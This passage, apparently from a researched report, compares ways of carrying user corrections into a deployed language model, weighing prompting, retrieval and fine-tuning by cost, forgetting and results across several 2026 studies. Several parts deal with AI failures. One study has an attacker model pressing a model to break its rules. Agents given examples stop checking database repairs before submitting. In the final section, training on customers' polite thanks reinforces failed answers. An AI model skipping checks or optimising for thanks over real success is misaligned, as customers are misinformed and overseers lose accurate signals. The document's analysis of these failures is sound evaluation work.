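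The benefit of adding samples also levelled off quickly. On the emails and blog posts, going from one sample to three raised the win rate by about 12% in relative terms, and going from three to seven added only about 3 percentage points to that gain. Generating new answers in each round mattered more. DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers generated all the rejected answers at the start instead.

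### A break-even sum

Once a company has its corrections, it can pay a little on every request to keep them in the prompt, or pay once to train them into the weights. If training has a fixed cost F, the corrections take up T tokens, and the model's owner charges p for each token it reads, training pays for itself after

n = F / (T × p)

requests. The sum below uses these assumptions:

- The corrections take up 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at the start of every request.
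- The model is Qwen3-8B. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed it at $0.195 per million tokens read and $0.44 per million tokens trained on.
- The training set has 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and training goes through it three times.
- After training, the model costs the same to run and behaves as well without the corrections as it did with them.

Training on 1.5 million tokens costs $0.66. Including the corrections in the prompt costs $0.00039 per request, so training becomes cheaper after about 1,700 requests, which a busy assistant might receive in a day.

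When many requests begin with the same text, prompt caching lets the vendor store the result of processing that text and charge less to reuse it. Thinking Machines charges $0.039 per million cached tokens, a fifth of the normal price, which raises the break-even point to about 8,500 requests.

The training run is also the smallest part of the fixed cost. Turning 1,500 words of corrections into 1,000 examples costs $10 if Claude Opus 5.5 writes them, at the $20 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Checking the trained model adds $300 if an employee spends four hours on it at $75 an hour.

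| What the fixed cost includes | Fixed cost | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.66 | 1,700 requests | 8,500 requests |
| Training run and examples | $10.66 | 27,000 | 137,000 |
| Training run, examples and checking | $310.66 | 800,000 | 4 million |

At 100,000 requests a month with caching, the company would save $7.80 a month and take more than three years to recover the $310.66. The prompt would also need some checking.

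Hosting can add more to the bill than any of these charges. Some vendors serve a fine-tuned model at ordinary per-token prices, but others require the customer to rent hardware for it. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, a fine-tuned model can run on a dedicated endpoint, billed by the minute on top of the training charge. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for one H100 graphics processor, or $5,760 for a month of continuous service. That rent replaces all per-token charges, including those for the corrections. If each request had 500 input tokens besides the corrections and 200 output tokens, the company would need about 19 million requests a month before renting became cheaper than paying per token with the corrections cached. Shutting down the deployment when idle would reduce the rent, but an assistant that serves customers is seldom idle for long.

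Retrieval lowers the cost of prompting further, though the saving may be proportionally smaller than the reduction in text. If the system finds the 200 tokens of corrections that a request needs, it sends a tenth of the text. But those tokens differ from one request to the next, so the company may have to pay full price for them. Each request would then cost half as much as one carrying all 2,000 cached tokens.

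Caching saves more on a larger closed model. Sending 2,000 tokens with each of 100,000 requests to Opus 5.5 costs $800 at the normal price of $4 per million tokens. Anthropic charges a twentieth of that price for cached text, which cuts the bill to $40, plus about $12 if the company has to store the text again every hour for a month. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same discount for GPT-6.2 Astra.

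Fine-tuning may not be available. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down its fine-tuning service, which is now closed to new customers. Existing customers can still train GPT-4.1 for a limited time at $25 per million tokens, or $37.50 for the run above, but OpenAI plans to retire that model. Reinforcement learning has cost much more than imitation. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, an older reasoning model.

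Computing costs therefore give a company little reason to train a small set of corrections into the weights, unless its traffic is very heavy or the corrections are very long. A stronger reason is that training sometimes produces better results, as it did for the stories and in DITTO. Even then, computing is rarely the largest expense. At Thinking Machines' prices, 1,000 steps of the story training would cost roughly $800, assuming that every story reaches its limit of 5,000 tokens and that each grading reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,500. The 500 hours of a reviewer's time for the rubrics would cost $37,500 at $75 an hour.

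All these calculations also assume that the company pays the fixed cost only once. If the refund period changes again next month, the company can update a prompt with one new sentence. To update a trained model, it needs to prepare new examples, run the training again and recheck the result, and the count of requests towards the break-even point restarts from zero.

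## Whether corrections last and add up

A heavily used assistant may receive hundreds of corrections in a year, and a method that works well for the first correction can fail as more accumulate. Advocates of training point out that corrections kept in the context take up limited space, while advocates of prompting point out that each round of training can overwrite what earlier rounds taught.

The simplest memory adds a note to the context for every correction. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that the notes grow in proportion to the number of corrections, but the total amount the model reads can grow with the square of that number. If each note takes 20 tokens and the model answers 100 requests between corrections, it will have read about 10 million tokens of notes by the 100th correction and about 1 billion by the 1,000th. Retrieving only the notes relevant to each request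 avoids most of this reading.

Training a model on new material can erase what it learned earlier. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six sets of sentences in turn. Afterwards it knew 12.6% of the facts, about a fifth of what a model learned when trained on all six sets together. Mixing earlier sentences into each new round, called rehearsal or replay, raised this to 31.0%, roughly half of what the model trained on all six sets together learned.

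Forgetting is easier to undo when corrections are kept as notes in the prompt than when they are trained into the weights. A note that drops out of the prompt is still in a file and can be put back, but restoring an older copy of the weights loses what the model learned after that copy was saved.

### Experience in the prompt, in the weights, or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks across four environments: fixing a Python library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries for one database. Within each environment, the agent worked through the tasks one after another, in five orders.

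The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then adapted, practised on the same task again and moved on, so the score measures how much earlier tasks had helped. One group of methods kept earlier attempts in the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. Another trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO or SDPO (the self-distillation method described earlier), and a third did both. The table shows success rates in percent.

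| Method | Python library | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Earlier attempts in the prompt | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Earlier attempts in the prompt, with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The last two rows use the policy with the best average, which kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once the space was full. Putting experience in the prompt helped far more than training on it. Adding GRPO to this policy raised the average by only another 2.2 points and lowered success with the file apps. GRPO helped more with a policy that also kept failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and improving results in all 20 combinations of environment and order.

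The database results are less favourable to prompting. GRPO alone did slightly better there than the best prompting policy, possibly because the database had 44 tasks and the other environments had 21 or 22, which gave training more time to catch up. Policies that kept failed attempts did no better than no adaptation, as we would expect from the copying experiments of Kwon and colleagues.

The comparison is not quite even for SDPO, which took three training steps per task while GRPO took eight. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested only one model, and an assistant in regular use would handle many more than 44 tasks.

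### Fewer lookups, but fewer checks

The agents' records suggest that examples helped so much because they reduced the need to explore. With earlier attempts in the prompt, agents searched the Python library less, almost stopped looking up how the apps worked and surveyed the laboratory less often.

On the database, the agent with examples also increasingly submitted repairs without running a query first. By the last task in one of the orders, it ran a query in none of its attempts, while the unadapted agent ran one in all 16. The company wants to correct this same fault in its own database assistant, and a prompt full of successful repairs could make it worse unless every session in the prompt includes a test.

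Adding GRPO largely restored the checks without bringing back the needless lookups. Querying fell at first, as it did with examples alone, then recovered later in training. In one file-app task, the agent had to split an electricity bill between roommates. With examples alone, it read back its payment requests in 6.2% of attempts and succeeded in 10 of 16. With GRPO added, it read them back in 43.8% and succeeded in all 16. The reward did not directly score checking, so checking probably returned because attempts that included it succeeded more often.

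However, checking doesn't guarantee a right answer. In one database task, the agent with examples and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and passed 2 of 16, while the agent with examples and SDPO never ran one and passed 6. The difficulty was a tie between two timestamps, which a trial run doesn't reveal unless the agent looks for it. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher success rates.

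### When training beat examples

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Qwen3-8B had to obey a list of complex rules while an attacker model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B faced 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20 and had only one attempt at each, which ruled out GRPO.

| Method | Success on later blocks | Success on all blocks at the end | Forgetting |
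|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The first column is closest to what Mirtaheri and colleagues measured, because it covers scenarios the model hadn't trained on. SDPO's lead is large there too. The forgetting figures deserve less weight, because they compare the model's final score on each earlier block with its best score on that block, and random variation alone would make them positive.

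The two studies differ most in what the agent had to learn. A database keeps the same tables from one task to the next, so an old session shows the agent where to find things. The attacker, however, may no longer use the trick shown in an old session. The model needed to follow its rules more consistently, and training seems to have taught it that better than examples did. A customer who argues for a refund after 60 days puts similar but milder pressure on the model.

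Training also made more use of each attempt in the second study. Fallah and colleagues kept attempts in a replay buffer and reused them for up to 50 SDPO updates, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues took one SDPO step on each batch. With another training method, reuse improved performance until attempts were 25 updates old, but performance became unstable beyond that.

### New tasks and changed facts

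The best method also depends on what changes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including GEPA, GRPO and SDFT, a form of self-distillation that holds the model close to its own previous version. (The method they call SDPO trains on preference pairs, so its results say little about the SDPO in the other studies.)

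In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points but lost nearly all of this gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. This happened partly because the test carried a single prompt from one subject to the next instead of keeping one for each. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

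The second test is closer to the refund period. The researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, in batches of 500, and others that had stayed the same. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the right answer. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of only 1.6 points on changed facts, but it was the only training method that did not improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other.

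All of these scores are low, and even GEPA got most of the changed facts wrong. None of the eight methods kept the new facts in a store and looked up the relevant one, which is how a company would normally handle a change of policy. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against packing hundreds of facts into one general prompt than against retrieval.

In the third test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The reports contain only a weak signal about this, so correct predictions were often luck. Accuracy on later years fell with GRPO and GEPA but rose to about 62% with SDFT. An innovativeness reviewer whose scores vary from month to month also gives a noisy reward, which is a reason to be careful about using GRPO on such scores.

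A final test required the agent to complete chains of up to ten linked steps in an email program. At every chain length, the agent did better with either a growing list of written advice or fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work than it did without learning. On three-step chains, the advice raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. At ten steps, every version's success rate was close to zero.

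### A prompt that grew from 5 lines to 195

Prompt optimisers usually run once, on a fixed set of tasks, but a company would have to rerun them whenever new failures appeared. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested such repeated runs with an agent built on GPT-5.5 and 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of problems that agents solve by typing commands.

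Each optimiser first worked on 12 of the 22 tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on all 22, gave the optimiser a second round on the full set and tested again. Meta Harness rewrites the code around the model, and RELAI-VCL can change both code and prompt.

| Agent | First 12 tasks | All 22, before the second round | All 22, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
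| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. Much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, some with task-specific details, which explains why the prompt helped on the old tasks but not on the new ones.

The sample is very small, as each agent tried each task only twice. GEPA succeeded in 24 of 44 attempts, one fewer than the unoptimised agent. On the ten new tasks alone, the figures imply 7 successes out of 20 for GEPA and 10 for the unoptimised agent. The researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, which performed best.

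Their explanation is still plausible. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and it checks for this during the search instead of afterwards. A company can take the same precaution with any of the four routes by keeping at least one test case for every past correction and running them all before it accepts a new correction. After 100 corrections, the company would then find out if a new rule about exchanges had broken the answer about refunds.

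### Changing prompt and weights together

Prompts adapt quickly, but training can achieve more, so *Learning, Fast and Slow* uses both from the start, alternating between them. GEPA evolves a set of prompts for the current model, and reinforcement learning then updates the weights for a few steps while the model works under those prompts. Each group of attempts at a problem uses several prompts, so the training compares prompts as well as answers. GEPA then runs again with the improved model.

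Combining reinforcement learning with prompts that held task-specific advice matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on predicting the output of code and on checking claims against documents. In mathematics, it needed about 1.4 times fewer steps. The model also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence at the same score. Because the prompts held the task-specific advice, less had to be trained into the weights.

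Smaller changes also left the model better able to learn the next task. The researchers trained one model on three tasks in a row, for 200 steps each. On the second task, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.6 points, from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method raised it by 21.3 points. In another test, a model first trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to nearly zero on claim-checking and stayed there, while one first trained with the combined method learned claim-checking almost as well as a fresh model.

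How much of the gain comes from the prompt and how much from the weights depends on the task. In claim-checking, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the evolved prompts alone 10.6% and the two together 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. A company with a mixed list of corrections will probably find a similar split, with some corrections that can stay in the prompt and never need training.

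### Moving lessons from the prompt into the weights

Another way to combine the routes is to use the context as a waiting room. New lessons go into the prompt first, and from time to time the company distils them into the weights and clears the space. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, repeat this in rounds:

1. The model plays a game whose rules nobody has explained, and receives only text describing what happened.
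2. It reads the record of each game and adds general lessons to a list.
3. Context distillation moves the lessons into the weights.
4. The improved model plays again and writes better lessons.

Within a round, success rose as the list of lessons grew, then levelled off. Distillation raised it further, and the next round started from there. The lessons had to be general. In a box-pushing puzzle, a model with no experience succeeded 7.5% of the time. Adding full records of earlier games to the prompt raised this to 10.9%, and adding written lessons instead raised it to 18.2%. After distillation, the success rate was 7.8% with the records and 21.4% with the lessons.

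Full records had worked very well for Mirtaheri and colleagues, but their best policy kept only successful attempts, and Dong and colleagues had no scores to select by. Lessons also worked better when the model had written them itself. In a second game, a small model reached 31.1% after distilling its own lessons and 22.7% after distilling a larger model's.

During distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. This largely preserved the student's general ability to follow instructions, while imitating the teacher's own answers steadily damaged it.

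*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to facts, skills and behaviour. The model reads a new piece of context, writes questions whose answers might depend on it, and answers them with the context in view. A copy of the model then learns to match those answers, and the internal states behind them, without seeing the context. This training changes only a small set of new weights in the feed-forward layers and leaves all earlier additions fixed.

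The researchers added 50 facts to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, one at a time. At the end, the better version of Cortex retained 88.9% of the improvement that the facts produced when placed in the prompt, and 99.8% of the model's other performance. ROME retained 28.5% of the improvement and AlphaEdit about 23%. Four older methods damaged the model within these 50 edits, making it repeat itself or run on in more than 86% of its answers. This happened in none of the answers with the better version of Cortex.

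Cortex depends on rehearsal, in which the model answers the old questions again before each update and training includes those answers. With rehearsal, accuracy on early facts stayed above 96% after 25 further edits. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in one version and 8.0% in the other. The earlier weights had not changed, but accuracy still fell because the new weights altered the computation that the earlier ones were part of.

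The model could state a new fact about 95% of the time, but it answered only 49.4% of the questions that required a further step, such as whether a customer can return the kettle. The 50 facts were compatible with one another, so the experiment didn't test replacing an earlier correction. If the refund period later changed from 30 days to 60, rehearsing the old question would teach the old answer again, so the company would first have to remove that question from the list.

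Customer service was also harder than stating facts. On τ²-bench, which simulates airline and shop customers, written advice in the prompt raised one model's success rate from 60.3% to 64.7%. One version of Cortex kept part of that gain, scoring 62.0%, but the other scored 56.3%, below the original 60.3%.

### When the feedback comes from people

Almost none of the feedback in these studies came from people. Programs checked the code, databases and puzzles, and the rest of the feedback came from known answers. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes feedback that a working agent might realistically get: a yes or no from a customer, or the right answer from an expert. Its experiments derive both from known results, so they don't test what happens when the customer or expert is wrong.

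People also can't give as much feedback as programs can. GRPO used 32 graded attempts for each of the 44 database tasks, or 1,408 attempts. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 117 hours. Picking one good session per task for the prompt takes far less work, so replacing programs with people should favour examples over reinforcement learning.

Some corrections should never become permanent. An engineer who asks for a one-line answer before a meeting may want the usual length afterwards. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps corrections that concern only the current task out of its long-term store, and developers should filter them out of training data too.

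Users' politeness may make the greatest difference. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small Qwen models did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year. Some of the simulated users thanked the assistant after a failure and gave up, as real customers do.

One judge, a separate model that read the users' reactions, counted this politeness as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. They then got worse because there were too few lessons, although most of the lessons were still correct. By day 60 they were no better than runs in which the model judged itself. In the two-week shopping runs, those with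 a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have worse final results (rank correlation −0.81).

In the τ²-bench runs, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, a customer who is told that the refund period is 14 days may thank the assistant and leave without knowing that the policy has changed. A company that trains on thanks would reinforce that error every night. An employee who knows the policy has to check those conversations before the company trains on them.
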